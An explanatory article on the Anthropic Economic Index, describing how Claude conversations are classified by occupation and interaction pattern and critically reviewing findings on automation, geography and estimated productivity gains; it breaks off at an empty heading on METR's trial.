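# The Anthropic Economic Index: tracking AI use across occupations

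## What the Index is, who runs it and how it classifies conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people and businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic launched the Index on February 10, 2025, to follow AI's effects on jobs and the economy over time. For each report, the company samples a large number of conversations with Claude, has Claude sort them by the kind of work they involve, and publishes the totals.

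The Index's unit of measurement, the task, comes from labor economics. Since the early 2000s, economists such as David Autor have treated a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over while others stay with the worker. Before the Index, researchers had used this idea to forecast AI "exposure", the share of tasks that a language model could in principle do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models could one day automate around half of all tasks in the economy. Such estimates don't measure whether anyone uses AI for those tasks yet. Alexander Bick and colleagues found in August 2024 that 39% of working-age American adults had used generative AI, but surveys like theirs depend on what people report about themselves. Experiments measure gains in output directly, but usually for a single kind of work, such as programming or customer service.

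In the Index's founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) argued that none of these methods could track actual use as the models improved. Usage records can track it task by task, and Anthropic can repeat the count whenever it likes, but the records cover only one company's customers. In its launch post, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that coding is probably overrepresented because the company advertises Claude for coding, and it did not present the data as a representative sample of AI use.

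### Team, advisers and funding

The founding paper lists fifteen authors from Anthropic, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods, Kunal Handa ran the experiments, Miles McCain built the technical infrastructure and Deep Ganguli guided the project. Anthropic now has a separate Economics team, whose members include Appel, McCrory, Massenkoff and Wilmers. Appel is first author of the January 2026 Index report, and Massenkoff and McCrory wrote a 2026 paper on AI's labor-market effects.

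In April 2025 the company added an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists. Verdict listed eight founding members: Tyler Cowen, Oeindrila Dube, John Horton, Anton Korinek, John List, Ioana Marinescu, Tomas Philipson and Silvana Tenreyro. By June the council had ten members, according to *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025). Korinek described the role as giving research guidance and feedback on Anthropic's economic impact assessments. He and List had already commented on early findings and drafts of the founding paper.

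Anthropic also funds research outside the company. On June 27, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced the Economic Futures Program, which offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical work on AI's economic effects. It also offered recipients $5,000 in credits for the API (the interface through which developers build Claude into their own software) and asked them to present findings within six months. The program also invited policy briefs of two to three pages on ideas that governments or organizations could adopt within 18 months. Those who wrote the best briefs were to present them at symposia at Georgetown University in September 2025 and the London School of Economics that November.

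A year later, in June 2026, Anthropic committed a much larger sum, $200 million, to an Economic Futures Research Fund. The money is part of $350 million in new investments described in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on July 22, the fund will mostly back projects of $5 million to $30 million and won't directly fund any below $1 million. One reason is that Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants. The 2025 awards paid for studies of how AI affects the economy, while the new fund is for large trials of remedies, such as retraining, income support and giving workers a financial stake in AI-driven growth. The new fund has no obvious place for a doctoral student who wants to test the Index's own data, though such a student was a natural applicant in 2025.

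Besides collecting its own data, Anthropic has asked governments to improve theirs. On March 6, 2025, less than a month after the launch, it sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. In a summary of them, Anthropic called for modernizing economic data collection, including the Census Bureau's surveys. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* includes a request to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey that separate personal from professional use.

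The demands had grown by June 2026, when Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) called for more money for statistical agencies, lasting funds for AI-specific surveys and a small government unit to track AI through the economy sector by sector. It also proposed requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on how customers deploy their models and what happens to workers. Anthropic concedes in the framework that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story."

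### From a conversation to an occupation

Suppose a user gives Claude a Python script that fails with an IndexError, the error Python raises when code requests an item past the end of a list. Claude proposes a fix, the user runs the revised script and pastes in the next error, and after four rounds the script works.

Anthropic classifies the conversations in the Index's sample with Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues described in a 2024 paper and that Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. Researchers don't read the conversations; they see only the totals and, for open-ended questions, short descriptions of groups of similar answers.

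First, a small model (Claude 3.5 Haiku in the founding paper) screens each conversation by answering yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes this a loose filter, and the Python conversation passes easily. Handa and colleagues found that 23% of the conversations that passed were not work, though most of those still resembled some occupation's tasks. For example, a person planning their own meals does what a dietitian would do.

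Claude then matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET holds 19,530 task statements, too many to fit into one prompt, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree. They converted each statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning and grouped statements with similar numbers into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude then proposed broader headings for each neighborhood, removed duplicates and assigned every task to a heading. The tree is designed to grow by the same factor at each level, so with 12 headings at the top and 19,530 tasks at the bottom, the middle level should have about 484 entries, the square root of 12 × 19,530. It has 474. To classify a conversation, Claude picks one of the 12 top headings, then one of about 40 headings beneath it, then one of about 40 tasks.

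The script would go first to information technology, then to a heading on programming and debugging, and finally to a task such as modifying software to correct errors. The last step is the least certain, because O*NET's tasks on performing "initial debugging procedures" and on diagnosing and resolving hardware, software or network problems could fit equally well. The choice has little effect on broad statistics but matters more for narrow ones, as a second test in the founding paper shows. Handa and colleagues had Clio group 2.8 million conversations by topic, matched the groups rather than the individual conversations to O*NET, and compared the results with those of the original method. The correlation was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, but fell as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. A claim that computing leads the usage records is therefore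 much more reliable than a ranking of individual tasks.

Human checks support the same conclusion. Anthropic's researchers read 150 examples and judged the label acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of O*NET tasks. With 150 examples, the last figure has a margin of error of five to six percentage points. The researchers used conversations on which users had sent Anthropic feedback, because the privacy policy allows staff to read those. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use. People may be more likely to send feedback when an answer was very good or very bad, and nobody knows how that affects the error rate.

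The Index then uses the task counts to calculate a total for each occupation. Many O*NET tasks belong to several occupations, and the Index divides a task's conversations evenly among them. If 1,000 conversations match a task that four occupations share, each occupation receives 250, whether it has ten thousand workers or a million. An occupation's total is the sum of N/k over all its tasks, where N is the number of conversations on a task and k is the number of occupations that share it.

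The procedure also doesn't identify the user's job. If a biologist or a hobbyist asks Claude to debug a script, the conversation still counts toward the occupations that debug software. An occupation's reported share of usage is therefore the share of conversations that resemble its tasks. O*NET also limits the classification because it describes American jobs, although people use Claude all over the world, and because its fixed list has no entry for work that AI may create.

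Before publication, Clio drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. This protects individuals and removes some statistical noise. It also makes rare use look the same as no use, which lowers any count of how many of an occupation's tasks involve AI. For request clusters, which Clio forms from what users ask for rather than from O*NET, Anthropic sets the minimums at 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

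### Automation, augmentation and the five primitives

The Index assigns each conversation one of five interaction patterns, because people can work with Claude on the same task in quite different ways. Directive and feedback loop conversations count as automation, in which Claude carries out the task with little human involvement. The other three patterns count as augmentation, in which a person works with Claude.

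| Pattern | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a whole task with minimal exchange | Formatting a document in Markdown |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The user mainly relays results from outside the chat | Pasting in one error message after another |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | Drafting a marketing plan, then asking for concrete metrics |
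| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants an explanation | Asking how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user wants their own work checked | Asking whether a database query is correct |

The Python conversation is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation even though the user was busy throughout. The label depends on the content of the messages. The pattern would have been learning if the user had asked why the list was too short, or task iteration if they had kept proposing changes to Claude's version. Claude can also answer "None" when no pattern fits. In another check, human raters agreed that Claude had picked the best label in 90.7% of 150 examples from feedback conversations.

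Even a correct label can mislead about how the work was done, because the records cover only the conversation with Claude. A request for a complete memo is classified as automation. If the user then spends an hour rewriting the memo, augmentation would be the better label, but Anthropic has no record of the rewriting. The January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, explains that API requests can't be linked to one another, so Anthropic analyzes each prompt and its reply separately (Anthropic, 2026). Through the API, the four rounds of debugging would become four separate records, each of which could look like a directive request. This may account for some of the difference in automation between the API and Claude's own apps.

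The same report introduced five "economic primitives", simple measures that Claude produces by answering further questions about each conversation. Task complexity covers how long a person would need without AI, how long the work took with it, and whether the conversation included more than one task. Human and AI skills covers Claude's estimates of whether the user could have done the task alone and how many years of education a reader needs to understand the prompt and the reply. Use case sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. AI autonomy is a rating from 1 to 5 of how far the user left decisions to Claude. Task success is Claude's own judgment of whether it completed the task.

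Automation describes how much the person takes part in a conversation, while autonomy describes how much there is to decide and who decides it. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user gives one instruction and takes the result, so the conversation is directive and counts as automation. But autonomy is low because the original text determines nearly everything about the answer, leaving Claude little to decide. A request to build a website can be just as brief but leave the layout, wording and code to Claude, which makes autonomy higher.

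Anthropic makes a more modest claim for the primitives than for the task labels. It tested them against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of feedback conversations, and for the API on internal and synthetic data. It looked mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning that conversations with higher scores should be harder, or more successful, on average, so the exact values are less reliable.

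Task success ratings call for the most caution because Claude is grading Claude's own work. A broken script often produces an error message, but bad legal advice can read like good advice, and a model that missed a mistake while writing may well miss it again while grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a related weakness. When a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude gives one even when the conversation contains almost no evidence for it.

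The model that classifies conversations also changes between reports. Anthropic used Sonnet 4 for its September 2025 report and Sonnet 4.5 for the next one. It says such switches usually have modest effects, but a small difference between reports could come from the new model rather than from a change in how people use Claude.

### Sampling, open data and outside researchers

Until 2026, every report used samples from short periods, generally seven days. The founding paper's task counts came from one million conversations between December 16 and 23, 2024, only on the Free and Pro plans of the Claude.ai app. The January 2026 report used a million conversations from the app and a million API records from November 13 to 20, 2025.

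In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the weekly snapshots with a sample of conversations from every day. The new data show why a single week is a risky basis for a trend. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a snapshot from that week would have overstated how much people usually use Claude for tax. The June report also added a classifier for what each conversation produces, such as a recipe or an app, and the first results of a survey that Anthropic had launched in April. The survey asks people about their jobs, which cannot be learned from the usage records. Its roughly 9,700 respondents are all fairly regular Claude users.

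Anthropic has published datasets with its reports since the launch, and outside economists have used them in studies of hiring. The files contain totals, such as the number of conversations per task, so outsiders can reanalyze the statistics but cannot use the conversations to answer new questions. A pilot in 2026 partly removed this limit. In its post "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude", Anthropic reports that three groups designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

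The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations while Claude assisted. This is compatible with a large share of automation in the Index, because a user who hands over a whole task has usually also decided what that task should be. The difference shows how much the results depend on the question researchers ask. METR studied how much time coding agents save, and the Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude.

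The contracts allowed the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, confidential information, material that might help people break its rules, and accuracy. The researchers otherwise depended on Anthropic, which picked partners it already knew, paid for the runs and kept the conversations on its own servers. It also checked every group description before handing it over, and removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the descriptions, depending on the study. The studies used no data from business customers.

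The three groups of researchers also had to write their questions without seeing the Claude conversations, and they couldn't check Claude's labels against them afterward. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people use chatbots there more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that worked in testing gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

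To test privacy, an outside team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data. The team failed, though it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which will make such links harder but will also hide more of the rare uses.

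## What the usage records show about tasks, automation and places

Software work makes up the largest share of usage in every Index report. In the first sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, which make up about 4% of US employment. Arts, design and media came second at 10.3%, probably because many people use Claude for marketing copy and other writing. Physical jobs hardly appeared. Use was also low at both ends of the pay scale, with waiters and anesthesiologists among the least represented.

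The table shows the main measures for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, in four samples. The last two columns don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit none of the five interaction patterns.

| Sample | Computer and mathematical tasks | Ten commonest tasks | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024–Jan 2025 | 37.2% | 21% | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 36% | 23% | 47% | 49% |
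| November 2025 | 34% | 24% | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 35% (newer occupation codes) | 19% | 53% | 44% |

### Coding moves out of the chat app

The first column looks almost flat, but its last figure isn't comparable with the others because Anthropic had switched to a newer version of the occupation codes, as a footnote in its March 2026 report explains. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic states that computing's share of app use had fallen 18% since August. If the new codes apply to both dates, August's share would have been about 43%, not 36%, so coding's share has probably fallen more than the table shows. Over the same six months, computing's share of API traffic grew by 14%.

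Much of that coding moved to Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads, edits and runs a programmer's files. The API sample includes Claude Code, so coding grew in the API data. But Claude Code splits a job into many small requests that each receive their own task label, so the share of the ten most common tasks rose only from 32% to 33%.

The share of the ten most common tasks on the app fell from 24% to 19%, partly because coding moved elsewhere and partly because of the academic calendar and advertising. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November and February. Anthropic found a drop of 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points where classes were in session. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% in a week that overlapped with Claude's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Some of the increase in variety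 therefore reflects who was using Claude that week.

Narrower changes often followed new features. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations after Claude gained web search. Writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% between the first sample and August 2025, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. They suggest that the models had become reliable enough that people spent less time fixing errors. However, the Index's labels for single tasks are its least reliable, and O*NET has two versions of "modify existing software to correct errors", one of which rose while the other fell.

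Education's share of conversations on the app rose more steadily than any other category's, from 9% in the first sample to 15% in November 2025. Anthropic's two Education Reports of 2025 examined university use. For the first, in April, the company analyzed about 575,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Computer science students produced more than a third of them, although they earn only about 5% of US degrees. In nearly half of the conversations, students sought an answer or a finished text with little back-and-forth. They could have been cheating or studying normally, and it is rarely possible to tell which from a transcript. The second report, in August, covered about 74,000 conversations by university staff. Developing courses accounted for 57% and research for 13%. Grading made up only 7%, but in about half of those conversations the educator handed most of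 the work to Claude.

Businesses that use the API use Claude less for teaching and more for office work. Office and administrative tasks, including email management, document processing and scheduling, rose by 3 percentage points to 13% of API traffic between August and November 2025. By February, the shares of sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting cold emails, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments, had each at least doubled. The API sample excludes companies that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, so it covers only part of Claude's business use.

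### How much of an occupation appears

A few popular tasks can give an occupation a large share of conversations, so Anthropic also measures task coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that appear in the records at all. In the first report, Handa and colleagues found that about 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, 11% had at least half and 4% had at least three quarters. Physical therapists had a quarter of their tasks covered, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

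By November 2025 the 36% had risen to 49%. Anthropic calculated the later figure by combining its reports, so a task that appeared in early 2025 still counts even if it was missing in November. A running total can't fall, and it can rise even when usage hasn't changed. For example, a task that averages 12 conversations per sample, just under the minimum of 15, would reach 15 by chance in about 23% of samples. Over four samples, the chance of reaching it at least once would be about 64%. A count from November alone would show how much of the increase came from new uses.

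The total barely changed in February 2026. Use of the app had become more varied, but Anthropic found that almost every task had already appeared in an earlier sample. Coverage is also a poor measure of how common AI use is within an occupation, because a task counts if it appears in as few as 15 in a million conversations.

### Did automation overtake augmentation?

In the founding paper, 57% of conversations counted as augmentation and 43% as automation. Later reports give 56% and 41% for the same period, and the table uses those figures. Anthropic's March 2025 update covered the weeks after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Computing's share peaked at 40% in that sample, and the balance between automation and augmentation hardly changed, though people asked for explanations more often.

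In August 2025, automation led augmentation by 49% to 47%. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% since the first sample. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models may need fewer corrections, or that people may have learned to trust Claude with more. They thought workers could be displaced if the models themselves were taking over more of their tasks, but that people who adapt well could earn more if the change came from users' learning.

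It is doubtful that automation really overtook augmentation. Appel and colleagues had switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 for labeling conversations, and when they labeled the August data with the older model, automation's share was 45% rather than 49%. Augmentation would then still have been ahead unless more than 10% of conversations fitted no pattern, and with Sonnet 4 only about 4% fitted none. The growth in directive use is better supported, since it appears with both models and across many occupations.

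The reversal in November has the same problem. Anthropic labeled that sample with Sonnet 4.5, and the automation share fell by four points, exactly the gap between the two models' labels for the August data. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it. The company also noted that automation was still higher than in the first sample, and judged that the underlying trend was upward.

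The shares of augmentation and automation changed little further in February. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, puts augmentation at 53%, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) puts automation at 44%. In that month's data, Anthropic also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier worked iteratively with Claude more often, and gave directive instructions less often, than newer users. This is evidence against the idea that people delegate more as they gain experience, although the longer-term group includes only those who liked Claude enough to stay.

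Another difficulty is that the most automated work may be moving off Claude.ai. An Anthropic study of 500,000 coding interactions, published in April 2025, classified 79% of conversations in Claude Code as automation, compared with 49% of coding conversations on Claude.ai. When programmers switch from Claude.ai to Claude Code, automation on Claude.ai can fall even though they are delegating more.

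The API figures should capture some of that movement, but they are hard to interpret. In August 2025, 77% of API records showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. In November, about three quarters were still automated. Anthropic reports that the share had fallen sharply by February, yet the same report describes coding as moving into "more automated workflows" on the API. Both could be true, because Claude Code had become a large part of the API sample, and a programmer who steers it through a long session may leave records that look more collaborative than those of a company's automatic email sorter. Until Anthropic separates Claude Code from other API traffic over the whole period, the fall is weak evidence that businesses are automating less.

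The boundary between automation and augmentation is also less firm than the percentages suggest. Anthropic's June 2026 report gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. It calls this a feedback loop, which counts as automation. The founding paper describes refining a piece of writing with Claude, such as a marketing plan, as task iteration, which counts as augmentation. It's hard to see why these two uses belong in different categories.

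Neither label shows what happens to a job. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, whose study of Copilot is discussed below, give the example of cash machines. The machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers grew because banks opened more branches. Anthropic has responded to the limits of the two labels by adding other measures, such as the autonomy rating it introduced in January 2026.

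### Countries and US states

To compare countries, Anthropic calculates the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI), which is a country's share of Claude usage divided by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's AUI was 2.1 in the November 2025 data, meaning its share of usage was 2.1 times its share of working-age people. Because the AUI compares shares, a country's value can fall even while its people use Claude more, if use elsewhere grows faster.

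In August 2025 Israel had the highest value, 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.57. The United States had 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India still ranked second in total usage because of its large population.

Income explains much of the pattern. Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1% higher GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% higher Claude usage per person, and Anthropic found the same slope in November. With that slope, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person. Richer countries also tend to have better internet access and more office jobs, so the correlation can't show that income itself is the cause.

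People also use Claude for different things in different countries. More than half of India's conversations in August involved coding, against roughly a third worldwide. Anthropic reported that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. In November, coursework was most common in poorer countries and personal use in richer ones, and Anthropic notes that Microsoft found a similar pattern. People in countries with high usage also automated less, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for differences in tasks. The researchers suspected that early users in any country may lean toward automation, but they had no direct evidence for it.

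Within the United States, occupations matter more than income for usage. In November, the share of workers in computing explained nearly two thirds of the differences in usage between states. In August, usage relative to population was highest in Washington, DC (3.82) and Utah (3.78), ahead of California (2.13). Utah's position is somewhat suspect because Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of its traffic might come from coordinated abuse, though they didn't think this drove their results.

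States with low usage have been catching up, and Anthropic has tried to estimate when all states would reach about the same level. It assumes that each state's distance from an AUI of 1, measured in logarithms, shrinks by a constant factor every three months:

ln AUI(now) = β × ln AUI(three months earlier)

A β of 1 would mean no catching up. Anthropic estimated β at about 0.77 for August to November 2025, a rate that would remove 90% of the gap in a little over two years. This estimate tends to exaggerate the speed of catching up, because a state whose August count was unusually high by chance will look closer to average in November even if its underlying usage hasn't changed. Anthropic then made a second estimate that used each state's mix of occupations to predict its August usage, which filters out some of the noise. This raised the estimate of β to as much as 0.89 and the time to about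 five years.

Anthropic revised the resulting range of 2–5 years in its next report. Using the February data, it estimated five years when it gave larger states more weight and nine when it counted all states equally. Even nine years would be fast, since earlier technologies of similar importance took about half a century to spread across the country. But six months of data can't support much confidence in a forecast that long, and one new sample moved the whole range. Countries with lower usage, meanwhile, showed no sign of catching up, as the 20 countries with the highest usage per person increased their share of population-adjusted usage from 45% to 48%.

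### Weekends, outputs and Claude Code

In the June 2026 report's daily samples, personal use rises from around 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks) on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On weekends, people ask for fewer slide decks and more medical advice. Work conversations at night and on weekends lean toward better-paid occupations, even when computing occupations are excluded. People also use Claude Code less for backend programming on weekends and more for building AI agents, trading programs and games.

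Anthropic also identified an output, something the user could take away, in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical products made up about a sixth, less than computing's share of tasks, perhaps because a question about software can end in an explanation.

People usually leave more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, even for the same kind of output. The average difference was 0.37 points on Anthropic's five-point autonomy scale, and Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same work. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's most capable models much more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained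 when both groups used Sonnet. The product isn't necessarily the cause, since people who choose a coding tool to write a blog post may be keener to delegate.

People can give Claude more autonomy and still decide what to build. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The study's labels also have a better check than most of the Index's. In more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labeled as creating or changing code, Anthropic's automatic records showed that code had changed.

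### Whom Claude's users represent

What people use chatbots for varies by company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which applied automated classifiers to a sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work by June 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, and that only 4.2% concerned programming. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were for work in November 2025 and about a third involved computing. The OpenAI study counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, but that can hardly explain an eightfold difference in coding. Treating Claude's users as typical would therefore greatly overestimate the share of chatbot use that is programming.

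The ChatGPT study also divides use differently, classing 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% as expressing something without either aim. Asking resembles the Index's learning pattern, but a request for a draft could be automation or augmentation depending on how the conversation continues. The two sets of percentages therefore can't be converted into each other.

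In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from the first nine months of 2024. They gave each conversation two sets of labels, one for what the user wanted to do and one for what the AI did. If a user asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI is teaching. In 40% of conversations, the two sets did not overlap at all. The Index's single task label doesn't make this distinction, which matters when a count of "covered" tasks is used to measure the work AI performs. Gathering information and writing were the most common user goals, and the work of interpreters and translators overlapped most with what Copilot did well.

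In a Census Bureau survey, 9.7% of US firms reported using AI to produce goods or services in early August 2025. About a quarter of firms in the information sector did, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. This fits the concentration of coding in Claude's API traffic, though the survey can't confirm the Index's figures for particular tasks.

Claude's usage records are best at showing how use of the same product varies between tasks, places and days, but the most frequent task isn't necessarily the most important. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions. Analyzing data took up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important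 to their results.

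## How much time AI saves: transcript estimates, a randomized trial and workers' reports

Usage records show what people ask Claude to do, but not how long the work would have taken without it. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated this from 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how long a skilled professional would need without AI and how long the user had taken with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

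The time savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum work that Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours.

To test whether Claude's time estimates were consistent, Anthropic ran different wordings of the question on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that the estimates were consistent but not that they were accurate. To test accuracy, Anthropic gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged their actual time. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.50 for the developers. The gap was wider on the logarithms of the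 times, where Claude's correlation was 0.46 and the developers' was 0.67. By that measure, Claude's estimates explain about a fifth of the variation in actual times, and the developers' explain nearly half. Claude also tended to overestimate, especially for short tasks.

The software test covered only the time without AI. The time with AI is harder to know because the transcripts leave out any work done after the chat. If someone spent 18 minutes with Claude on a 90-minute task and then 27 minutes checking and rewriting the result, the transcript would suggest a saving of 80%, but the actual saving would be 50%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that earlier randomized trials mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

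### From saved minutes to national growth

To estimate the effect on the whole US economy, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. It holds that a gain in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. For each task in each occupation, Anthropic calculated:

contribution = occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

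Suppose analysts earn 2% of all US wages and spend a quarter of their time writing reports, and Claude cuts an hour of this work to 12 minutes. The ratio of the two times is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.61. Faster reports would therefore raise US labor productivity by 0.02 × 0.25 × 1.61, or about 0.8% in total. That is 0.08 percentage points a year if the gain were spread over ten years.

Anthropic added up these contributions and got 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, which would roughly double the growth rate since 2019. If every saving were 80%, as in the example, Claude would have to speed up about 11% of the country's working time, weighted by wages, to reach that total. Software developers account for 19% of the total, more than any other occupation.

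The wage figures come from government statistics, but Claude made all the time estimates, including how workers divide their day between tasks. Anthropic assumed that everyone would adopt AI for the tasks it had observed and that the models would never improve. It presented the result as an exercise rather than a forecast, and suggested that 1.8 points might be a rough lower bound as models get better. TIME called the method unorthodox and advised readers to treat the numbers with caution.

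In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with its larger samples from the app and the API, and changed some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Extra US labor productivity growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Savings discounted for task success | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Tasks within a job are complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 |
| Complements, and discounted for task success | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
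| Tasks within a job are substitutes (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 |
| Original method with rare tasks included | About 5 |

Anthropic discounted each task's time saving by multiplying it by the task's success rate. Claude had judged 67% of app conversations and 49% of API records successful. The discount treats a failed attempt as saving no time, but a failed attempt often wastes the user's time, so 1.2 points could still be too high.

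The elasticity describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The analyst from the example works 40 hours a week, ten of them on reports. Claude cuts the ten hours to two, so the same week's work takes 32 hours and the analyst is 1.25 times as productive. Anthropic's formula gives this result with an elasticity of 0.5. The original method, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1, gives 1.5 times. It assumes that the analyst still spends ten hours on reports and writes five times as many, and that the extra reports are worth having. An elasticity of 1.5 gives 1.63 times. Anthropic didn't estimate which value is realistic, and it probably differs between jobs. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster must still spend the same hours in class.

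The January report's baseline matches the original 1.8 points, but this doesn't confirm the original estimate, because Anthropic says in a footnote that it chose its cutoff to reproduce that result. The new sample is ten times as large and contains many more rare tasks, so Anthropic had to decide which ones to count. It required at least 200 observations per task. When it included every task with at least 15, the estimate rose to roughly 5 points. There is some logic to choosing 200, since the old minimum of 15 in 100,000 conversations is equivalent to 150 in a million. But the method assumes that once a task passes the minimum, every American who does it will work faster. A bigger sample with a fixed minimum would therefore produce a higher estimate even if nobody used AI any differently. The cutoff affects the result more than the success discount or the elasticity does, and neither report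 gives evidence for where to set it.

### Success on longer tasks

Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks. In the API records, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic's fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the fitted line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours. This is probably in part because people on the app can break up a long job and correct Claude along the way, whereas each API record contains a single prompt and reply. Claude estimated both the length of the tasks and whether they succeeded.

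These figures resemble the "time horizons" published by METR, which gives models a fixed set of software tasks and finds the length at which they succeed half the time. METR estimated 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which came out just after Anthropic collected its data. But Claude's users choose which tasks to bring. If Claude could do half of all ten-hour tasks and people knew which half, they would bring only those, and the success rate would be close to 100%. A better model might also leave the rate unchanged, because people might give it harder work. So the 19 hours can't be read as measuring what Claude could do with any task of that length.

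Users seem to gain most from difficult tasks, even though Claude fails at them slightly more often. Anthropic found a ninefold speedup on the app for prompts that take a high school education to understand, and a twelvefold speedup for those that take a college degree. Claude succeeded on 66% of college-level prompts, compared with 70% of prompts below high school level.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

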